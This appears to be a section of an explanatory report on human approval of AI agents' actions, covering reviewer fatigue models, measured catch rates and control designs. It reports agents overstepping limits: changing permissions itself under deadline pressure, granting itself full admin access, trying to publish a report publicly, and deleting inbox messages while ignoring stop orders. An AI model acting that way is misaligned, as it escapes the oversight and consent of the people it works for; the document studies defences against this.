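Standing rules and classifiers reduce the number of prompts, but they still leave some actions for a person to decide. Each review is another chance to catch a mistake, but Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that adding reviews can make a system less safe if each one also tires the reviewer. He compares a system that requests approval for five actions a day with one that requests it for five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the second system's reviewer may be approving everything, even though that system looks safer.

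*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Turan, an independent researcher, tested his idea in a computer simulation. He chose the curve that describes how the reviewer tires without fitting it to anyone's behaviour, so the simulation can show what would happen if people tired in this way, but not whether they do.

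### How the model works

An agent proposes actions, and a program called the guard gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. The guard runs any action that scores below a threshold and sends the others to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more reviews.

The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance that she stops a dangerous action that reaches her. At her ℓth review it is

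*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Here *C* is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. Up to that point she catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers the share she catches by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches all of them up to her 25th review, 80% at her 35th, and 20% from her 65th onwards.

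If the guard sends the reviewer too few requests, it runs dangerous actions without asking, but if it sends too many, she is tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Each harmless request she reviews makes her less likely to stop the dangerous actions that come later. If a dangerous action would have been her 40th review, one extra harmless request makes it her 41st, and her chance of stopping it falls from 70% to 68%. An adversary can also exploit an overloaded reviewer.

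Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled himself: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He counted the last two groups as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
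| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, the safest setting sends her only some of the actions. With a capacity of 25, it sends her about 80 of the 125. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with about 47 if she reviews everything.

These rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult cases and two-thirds of the actions he included count as dangerous. He claims only that the curve has this shape, with the safest setting somewhere below full review.

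### Choosing 40 of 100 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. Her reliability averages about 94% if she reviews only 40 actions, but about 56% if she reviews all 100. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, reviewing everything stops 5.6 of them on average.

Whether reviewing only 40 actions is safer depends on which 40 the guard picks. If it picks at random, they contain 4 of the dangerous actions on average, and the reviewer stops about 3.8. If it sorts well enough to include 8, she stops about 7.5. The shorter list is safer only if it contains more than about 59% of the dangerous actions, the break-even share *s* given by 0.94 × *s* = 0.556.

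The same reasoning shows when to stop adding to the list. Adding a 41st review lowers her average reliability by about 0.6 points. It helps only if the added action is at least about 27% as likely to be dangerous as the average action already on the list. Since 8 of those 40 actions are dangerous, the added action's risk must be at least about 5%. The 60 actions left out have an average risk of 3.3%, so adding a typical one would do more harm than good.

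The guard could avoid this trade-off if it could put the riskiest actions first. The reviewer's first 40 reviews would then include 8 dangerous actions, of which she would stop 7.5. She would stop about 0.6 more in the other 60, for a total of about 8.1. A late review does no harm if no dangerous action comes after it. But an agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its requests arrive in the order of the work.

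Whether a real guard can pass the 59% mark depends on the work. In Anthropic's March test, the quick first stage of its classifier flagged few ordinary actions but most of the real overreach, so a person who reviewed only the flagged actions would see most of the overreach in a short list. But auto mode missed most of the unauthorised changes in the test by Ji and colleagues, and reviewing only a list that incomplete would be worse than reviewing everything. Turan's own guard also struggled with his hard cases. To catch every dangerous action, it had to flag nearly every safe one too, and a stronger language model separated them only slightly better.

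### Assumptions behind the result

In the model, a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers do, and that more danger would therefore get through than his figures suggest.

Turan assigned the risk labels using his own judgement. To see how far others might disagree, he had a language model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority view matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

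A language model playing three roles is a poor substitute for three people. The roles may share the model's blind spots or exaggerate the attitudes it was told to adopt. The exact settings of 64% and 72% therefore depend on contestable labels, but the 59% in the worked example does not, because it comes only from the fatigue curve.

The model also uses "dangerous" broadly, for actions that need approval, including some that a reviewer needn't refuse. Turan's examples include a command that discards work the developer hasn't yet uploaded, which the developer may well want to do. Some of the "dangerous" requests that get through could therefore be ones that a careful person would have allowed.

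The order of the actions also affects the results. If the dangerous ones were evenly spaced, the modelled reviewer would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them under full review, for capacities of 10, 25 and 50. Turan reports 69%, 57% and 39%, so his dangerous actions probably came rather late in the queue, which makes full review look worse.

The model also leaves out recovery. Reliability falls in a straight line, however long the reviewer rests between requests. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who assumed a different curve. Their simulated expert's performance improves to a peak, then declines along an S-shaped path to a floor. They ignore recovery within a session but reset the expert between sessions, as if after a night's sleep. They took the general shape of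 the curve from psychological research on fatigue, but tested their system on simulated experts who classified images.

The result depends a good deal on the curve. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and sinks towards 70%. For the same 100 actions, average accuracy is then about 93% over 40 reviews and 81% over all 100, so the shorter list is safer only if it contains more than about 87% of the danger. The less a reviewer tires, the better the sorting has to be. If the reviewer never tires, leaving any dangerous action off the list makes review less safe.

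### The same example with measured catch rates

The testers' catch rate in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the rates in between, so the simplest assumption is that the rate fell steadily over the first 50 prompts and then stayed constant.

| Assumed reviewer | Average reliability over 40 reviews | Average reliability over 100 reviews | Share of danger the 40 must contain |
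|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve, capacity 25 | 94% | 56% | 59% |
| Example curve from Zhang and colleagues | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| Anthropic's testers, steady fall | 12% | 8% | 65% |

The break-even share moves only from 59% to 65%. It depends on how steeply reliability falls relative to its starting level, so the starting level itself cancels out. Other assumptions about the missing part of the curve give somewhat different shares. If the testers held at 17% for 25 prompts and then declined steadily until the 50th, the share would be 61%. If they dropped to 5% after only ten prompts, it would be 78%.

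But a shorter list barely helps a reviewer with the testers' catch rates. When the list of 40 includes 8 of the 10 dangerous actions, she stops 1.0 instead of 0.8, while Turan's reviewer stops 7.5 instead of 5.6. Even if the guard put all 10 on the list, she would stop only 1.2.

In Turan's model, human attention is excellent but scarce, so rationing it helps. Rationing can't help much when reviewers, like the testers, miss most of the danger even when fresh.

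This also makes it harder to justify asking the person about every doubtful action. The guard in Turan's simulation can only run an action or ask about it. *Headroom*, the software he built around the same ideas, can also block an action without asking. If the reviewer stops only one dangerous action in eight, blocking the worst ones outright would protect the user far better than asking, provided the guard doesn't block too much legitimate work.

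### Alert fatigue among security analysts

Of the jobs that researchers have studied for a long time, the security analyst's is the most similar to the reviewer's. In a security operations centre, software watches an organisation's computers and raises alerts, and analysts decide which ones need investigation. Nearly all the alerts are false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who checked 100 alerts a day would see a real attack about once in 100 working days.

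Under this load, analysts skim by severity, rely too heavily on the software's own scores, or write rules that silence whole classes of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly treat as attacks, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the site can tolerate.

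Only the drop in accuracy would provide a curve for Turan's model, but the evidence their survey cites for it is analysts' own descriptions of declining judgement and similar reports from practitioners. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for experiments on analysts' performance, noted that researchers had published few quantitative studies of it, partly because the experiments are hard to run.

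*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three laboratory simulations designed to measure how well people sustain attention at a security console, all developed for the US Air Force. In one, participants watched a stream of network records for matching entries. Detection fell by about 15% on average over the session, but the change depended heavily on how common targets were and how quickly records arrived. When targets were fairly common and records arrived quickly, performance changed by about 0.5%. When targets were rare and records arrived quickly, participants were detecting 43.75% of targets by the end of the session, compared with around 77.5% in the other groups.

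Dangerous requests from an AI agent are rare, so the worst of these results may be the most relevant. But "rare" in this experiment meant 5% of the time, hundreds of times more often than real attacks appeared among the alerts at the site above. The sessions in the three studies lasted less than an hour, while the review cites military analysts who worked ten and a half hours a day with few breaks. Spotting a match in a list is also much simpler than judging whether a command is safe.

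A later experiment suggests that performance doesn't have to decline. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, had network-defence analysts watch three screens of simulated alerts in two hour-long sessions. Detection improved over the hour for 24 of the 25 participants when the task stayed at its hardest level throughout, but fell for 24 of the 25 when it began easy and grew steadily harder.

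Practice may explain the improvement, since people were still learning an unfamiliar task. The decline is hard to attribute to fatigue because the task was becoming more difficult. If the same holds for reviewing an agent's actions, a person's reliability depends on both how demanding the requests are and how many she has answered. Turan's formula counts 30 trivial requests and 30 difficult ones as the same load.

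A larger study, Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), looked at whole investigations. Its 148 participants each investigated two alerts, some by hand and others with an AI product from Dropzone AI. Those working by hand covered 29% fewer of the expected steps in the second investigation than in the first, compared with 16% fewer for those using the AI product. The industry group attributes the decline to fatigue, but two alerts are very few to tire anyone, and the second was a different problem that may have been harder to investigate fully. Accuracy fell less than thoroughness among those working by hand, with 68% reaching the right conclusion on the first alert and 63% on the second.

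None of these results supplies the curve that Turan's model needs. He proposes measuring it with real reviewers and believes this would produce the first such curve for agent actions. Companies that run agents already hold some relevant data, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how acceptance rates shift as people tire. But acceptance rates alone can't show whether reviewers are tiring or the agent is improving. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to include requests they know to be dangerous and randomize when each appears.

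## Applying these lessons to human approval of AI agents

The best defences against stolen sign-ins and fraudulent resets use software to check a fact instead of relying on a person's judgement. A security key compares a web page's address with the one it registered. A well-designed reset tool stays locked until someone enters a valid code. Software can't decide whether an AI agent should run a command by checking a single fact, because the answer depends on what the user wanted and what the command will do. Some of these defences can also be used with agents, but each solves only part of the problem.

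### Sign-in, recovery and agent approval compared

| | Sign-in prompt | Account recovery | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person has to judge | Did I start this sign-in? | Is this caller the employee? | Does this action fit my task, and what will it do? |
| Who decides | The account holder | A help-desk worker, usually a stranger to the caller | The user who set the task |
| Usual source of a bad request | An intruder with the password | An impostor | The agent's mistake, or instructions hidden in something it read |
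| What a wrong yes allows | A session | Control of the login | One action, or many if the approval is a standing one |
| What software can check | The page's address, the device | A recovery code, the number on file | The recipient, the files, the destination |

An employee asked to approve a sign-in usually knows whether she started it, but a user expects every approval request from an agent working on her task, so she has to judge what each action would do.

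Deception also matters less with agents. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant built to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself. An impostor might use the same details to pressure a help-desk worker, but here nobody was lying, so training people to spot fraud would not have helped.

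The possible damage differs too. Security staff can end a stolen session, as ReliaQuest's did, but nobody can recall an email or restore a database that has no backup. Approval beforehand matters most for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, while checking the agent's work afterwards may be enough for the rest.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

People blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 59.6% of overreach in the per-action group of Yan's experiment. The two experiments differed in almost every way that could matter.

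| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 7 of 18 |
| Wording | The text of a command | A plain description, with the amount, recipient or data |
| Main job | Finishing a coding task | Supervising the assistant |
| People | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
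| What counted as bad | A clearly dangerous command | Anything beyond the task, even if the participant welcomed it |

The number of prompts probably explains little of the gap, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions. The definition of a bad request doesn't explain it either. Yan's broader definition lowered her participants' score because it counted phoning the airport as bad, and 30 of the 34 were happy for the assistant to do that. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%.

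The share of bad requests is a more likely cause. Someone who sees an unrequested action every two or three prompts soon learns to look for the next one, but Anthropic's testers didn't have that experience. People watching simulated network records were also worst at detecting targets when the targets were rare and the records arrived quickly.

Whether judging requests is the participants' main job may matter as much as plain wording. The participants in Yan's study and the volunteers studied by Hossain and colleagues did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they had nothing to do except judge requests. Both groups also saw many bad requests, so it is hard to credit plain wording alone for Yan's higher figure.

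Neither experiment varied one of these factors while holding the others constant. A better test would give similar people the same actions and change only the share of bad requests, then repeat the comparison with different wording. Hossain and colleagues also want future studies to vary the share of bad requests.

Yan's participants reached 60% while 94.1% of the required actions still went ahead. But a developer at work is more like Anthropic's testers, so an employer that expects her to catch 60% of dangerous commands is probably far too optimistic.

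### Fewer prompts

Many services reduce sign-in prompts by remembering a trusted device. An agent's software can similarly let routine actions run and ask only when the user has a real choice to make. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual actions, which suggests they give plans more thought. People may also prefer to be asked partway through a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to one at the end.

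However, agents can depart from a plan when they meet an obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A user who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect the agent to try to publish it.

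Approving a plan therefore works only if software also checks for departures from it, such as a destination that the plan didn't name. Without those checks, the user sees fewer prompts because the agent can do more without approval. As in the model of a tiring reviewer, a shorter list of actions to review helps only if it includes most of the dangerous ones.

### Typed confirmation

Some programs make the user type a word, or the name of the item being deleted, before continuing. In number matching, the number appears on another screen, but the text for a typed confirmation is usually right beside the input box. The user can copy a database name like "orders-db" without considering whether the agent should delete that database.

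Typing a confirmation prevents an accidental click, and a few seconds' delay is a minor inconvenience before an irreversible action. Typing makes the approver pay some attention, but it doesn't ensure that she understands what she is approving. If she has to do this several times a day, she will probably learn to do it automatically.

A better version would ask the user to type the name of the database she wants to delete before showing her the agent's proposal. The software would then compare her answer with the agent's target. If she names the test copy but the agent has chosen the live database, the software blocks the deletion, even if she suspects nothing. Asking first also helps because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

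This method can catch a wrong target but not a hidden effect. If the user correctly names a script that also deletes the source code, the two names match and the script runs.

### Approval for one action, with an expiry

An employee who approves an intruder's push prompt opens a session in which the intruder can do many things. An approval for an agent can be much narrower. In Vuppala's hypothetical example, an employee asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard.

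1. The software takes Emily's identity from her sign-in and finds the dashboard in a catalogue of those she may know about. If two match, it asks her to choose.
2. It shows her exactly what the assistant will submit.
3. When she confirms, it records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one thing the assistant may do, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
4. The system that receives the request compares it with this record and accepts it once. If the assistant wants a different dashboard or a higher level of access, Emily has to confirm again.

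The permission expires if the assistant doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the assistant repeats the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

Binding an approval this way prevents the agent from getting a yes for one action and then performing another. Hossain and colleagues cite research on this problem, called "approval laundering". Their own design checks the action again if its details change after the user reviews it.

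The same command can also have a different effect later, for example if someone edits a settings file it reads. The software can guard against this by recording a fingerprint of each file the command uses, a short value that changes if the contents do. It can't do the same for a web page or a live database that changes every second. Making approvals expire limits this risk, but if they expire very quickly, users have to approve the same action twice.

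Binding also doesn't prevent bad decisions. In the invoice example, the forbidden rows would still have gone to the auditor even if the approval had been perfectly bound.

### A key press the agent cannot produce

Some agents can control the user's screen or run commands with all of the user's permissions. If such an agent can press its own approve button, a recorded approval does not prove that the user approved. Biometric Update suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but that riskier ones should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check.

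A passkey signs a random challenge when someone signs in. A service could instead derive the challenge from the details of an agent's proposed action, so the signature would be valid only for that action. The user should read those details on a device the agent doesn't control, such as her phone, because an agent that can alter her screen could show her one action and submit another.

A phishing-resistant security key protects even an employee who believes a false story, because it won't work on the wrong site. When the key is used to approve an agent's action, there is no wrong site to detect, so it proves only that someone was present and pressed it. That person may be as tired or hurried as anyone who clicks a button, and requiring a key press after every command would soon make it another habit.

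### Isolation

ReliaQuest lost little because its employee's approval let the attackers see one dashboard but not open the applications. Isolation can limit the harm from approving an agent's actions in the same way. If an agent works in a separate copy of a project, with no live passwords and no network connection, a mistaken approval can damage only the copy. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it works even when reviewers are tired.

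Anthropic describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the network or the host machine. A developer under pressure may allow a little more access each week until the isolation provides very little protection.

An agent also cannot be fully isolated if its work has to affect the outside world. An agent that books travel must eventually spend money, and one that answers customers must send messages. The organisation can still limit the damage from a mistaken approval with a spending cap, a fixed list of recipients, or read-only access to customer records.

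### Prompts that state the consequences

The prompt in the invoice example didn't show where the attachment came from, which was the fact that mattered. Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that does. It shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top, followed by the earlier steps and the agent's exact proposed action. A statement just above the buttons links the earlier steps to the action: the attachment came from the raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor. The prompt does not label this a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with her restriction. She can also open the records behind the statement.

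| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Also the action's exact details | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Also the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

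Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. After adjustment, arranging those facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. This arrangement saved people about five seconds per decision compared with the log. Both fuller prompts were much more tiring than the short description, so they suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

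The arrangement made no difference in the hardest cases, where the violation hinged on a dependency across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either design. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short for these cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The statement can also be wrong. Every statement in the user study was correct, but in real use a monitor has to produce them. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. If people approved all 7 missed violations because the prompt looked reassuring, and approved the other 113 at the 24.2% rate, they would approve about 29% overall. The prompt would then lose roughly half its advantage over the log. When its records of the agent's actions were incomplete, the monitor detected only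 63.8% of the violations that built up over several steps.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that a prompt show whether the user can reverse the action, and that it let her specify whether she is refusing only that action or the whole approach. An agent told only "no" may try another way to do the same thing.

### Requests to widen an agent's access

A help-desk reset is dangerous because it replaces the credentials that every later sign-in depends on. Approving a request to give an agent more access, or to switch off one of its checks, has a similar effect because the agent may no longer need to ask the user about many later actions.

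These requests can look like ordinary steps in a task. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier caught the mismatch. A person who saw only the role's name might well have approved it, since she had just asked the agent to arrange access.

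The lessons from account recovery suggest that another person should decide, using a channel the agent can't influence. In Vuppala's design, the assistant can check permissions, but only a separate service holds the credential for changing them. That service acts only after a designated approver agrees, and it reads the account, dashboard and access level from the recorded request, not from anything the assistant writes. It also checks that Emily still qualifies for access and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the assistant tries to change the permission directly, the application blocks the attempt and records it in a log that the assistant can't edit.

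The approver should contact the requester through the staff directory, as a careful help-desk worker would, rather than through a link in the agent's message. New access should also expire when the task ends, so that permissions for urgent jobs don't accumulate.

A second person who receives 40 access requests a day will probably start approving them without checking, like a manager who confirms resets without speaking to the employee. A developer who works alone could instead make access changes only from a separate account and have them take effect the next morning, when she is no longer trying to finish the task.

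Many approval prompts also include a button such as "don't ask again", which lets the user widen the agent's permissions when she is most impatient. Moving this option to a settings page would make her stop and look for it. An employer could also require a colleague to approve the broadest permissions.

### A design for an agent that deploys software

Suppose an online shop has eight engineers, and each supervises an agent that writes, tests and releases changes to the shop's software. The hypothetical design below sorts the agents' actions by how much harm they could do and whether the engineers could undo that harm.

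| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| Runs without a prompt | Reading code, editing an isolated copy, running tests there, releasing to a test site with no customer data, returning to the previous version when a release fails |
| Blocked | Sending code or passwords outside the company, deleting the live database or its backups, editing logs, turning off monitoring |
| Goes to the engineer | Releasing to customers, changing the structure of the live database, anything the software can't classify |
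| Goes to a different person through a separate system | New access for the agent, changes to this table, switching off a check |

The agent must not be able to change the blocks, and a busy engineer shouldn't be able to remove them with one click. Claude Code has a category of such blocked actions, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave that mode or run the command herself.

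On a typical day, each agent might take 300 actions, of which 285 run, 9 are blocked and 6 go to the engineer. She can spend five minutes on each of the six, or half an hour altogether. Reviewing all 300 at 33 seconds each, the median time with the consequence prompt, would take two and three-quarter hours.

One of the six is a release that removes an old column of phone numbers from the customer database. The prompt begins with her instruction from that morning: "Release the new checkout page." It then shows that the release will replace the current version for 5% of customers and delete 2.1 million phone numbers, and that it can't be undone after the nightly backup expires. Because the deletion appears next to her instruction, she has a good chance of noticing that she never mentioned phone numbers.

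She refuses the deletion but allows the new page, so the agent prepares a release without the deletion. She approves this version on her phone with a passkey. The approval applies to only one build and lasts 30 minutes. If the agent changes a file in the meantime, the build's fingerprint no longer matches the one she approved, and the release stops.

The new version goes to 5% of customers first. If she has missed something and checkouts start to fail, the software returns those customers to the old version without waiting for her.

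The company also needs to test the controls themselves. Vuppala recommends giving an agent a verified user and an urgent reason, then letting it try to change a permission directly. The application should refuse, and the user's permissions should stay as they were. In a similar test here, the agent would try to delete a dummy backup with the same protection as the real ones.

### Measuring the catch rate with test prompts

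The design still depends on the engineers to catch bad releases, and their approval rate can't show whether they do. The company can measure this safely by occasionally replacing the text of a genuine prompt with a dangerous request, as in Anthropic's experiment. The software then tells the engineer it was a test and shows her the real request.

The number of tests depends on how precise the answer must be. For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, with the usual 95% confidence, the number needed is about

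*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

The number of tests required is highest when the catch rate is 50%. With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. So if the engineers stop 48 of 96 test requests, their true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 tests, but 96 are enough to distinguish a team that performs like Anthropic's testers from one that performs like Yan's participants.

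The eight engineers together answer 48 prompts a day. With two tests a day, the company would have its 96 results in about ten weeks. But two in 48 is probably far above the real share of dangerous requests, and the tests may keep the engineers alert. If so, the measured rate would be higher than the rate for a team that had no tests. One test every two days would reduce this problem, but the measurement would take about nine months.

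Several other choices affect the result:

- The software should choose at random when each test appears.
- The tests should resemble plausible mistakes, such as a release that includes an unrequested deletion. If every test is an absurd command, the engineers will learn to recognise tests instead of danger.
- The company should also record how often the engineers refuse good requests.
- Staff should know that tests happen, though not when, and managers shouldn't punish a missed one. An engineer who fears for her job will refuse anything unfamiliar.

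The results describe the team better than any one member. Each engineer would see only about 12 of the 96 tests, which gives a margin of error of about 28 percentage points for someone who catches half of them. The team's rate can therefore hide large differences, with a few engineers catching nearly everything and others almost nothing.

If the engineers catch 15% of the tests, asking for their approval does little to protect customers, and the company should block more, isolate more or improve the prompt. If they catch 80%, their review is worth the half hour it takes. Some bad releases will reach customers at either rate, so the release goes to only 5% of customers at first.

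### The case for keeping human approval

Given the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, an employer might reasonably ask whether to drop human approval. One argument for keeping it is that some questions depend on information only people have. A classifier can't tell whether the shop promised a supplier to keep the old phone numbers if nobody wrote the promise down. To use human attention where it adds most, software could decide what it can and send people the cases where it lacks evidence, with the gap stated in the prompt, as Hossain and colleagues suggest.

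Approval also supports accountability. Vuppala notes that when an agent uses a shared administrator account, the log shows that the account changed a permission but not who wanted the change or who agreed to it. Even when a named person makes a bad decision, an accurate record of what they saw and approved lets an investigator find out how it came about.

Human oversight of some AI systems will also become a legal duty in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of that part of the EU AI Act, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

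The duty does not apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. According to National Law Review, the listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and their original start date was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

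Whether the duty covers an agent depends on what the agent does. It probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that releases software for an online shop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

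The article sets no minimum catch rate either. But a company that must show that its people can "effectively" oversee a system would struggle to do so with a log of approvals, since careless reviewers produce the same log. Results from test prompts would be much better evidence.

The required way to stop the system should be a control that cuts off the agent's access, because an instruction to the agent is a poor substitute. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

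### The case that approval shifts the blame

The strongest objection to human approval is that it can make one person responsible for failures she had little chance of preventing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the companies that build agents, the organisations that deploy them and the people who use them should share oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. Companies urge users to check an agent's work but give them few means to do so, and after an accident everyone else can point out that the user approved the action.

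Clorox and Cognizant have already had this kind of dispute over the help-desk resets, and they at least had a contract describing their duties. A developer who clicks through an agent's prompts usually has no say in how many appear or what they show.

Overseeing an agent may also make people worse at overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. They also warn that developers may train future systems on users' responses. If users approved some actions carelessly, an agent trained on those responses could learn that its users accept such actions.

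They propose that developers add deliberate friction at important points, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to notice signs of fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. These measures seem sensible, but their paper doesn't test them. One drawback of rotation is that a fresh reviewer knows less about what the agent has been doing.

The objection is a good argument against using approval as the main safeguard, but a weaker one against having it at all. Without a person approving its actions, the agent would still make mistakes, and it would be harder to establish who had agreed to what. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The supplier would answer for whether the prompt described the action correctly and whether the software ran only what the user approved. The employer would answer for how much access the agent had, how many prompts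 each engineer received and whether anyone had measured the catch rate. The engineer would answer for refusing a request when the prompt clearly showed the harm and she had time to read it.
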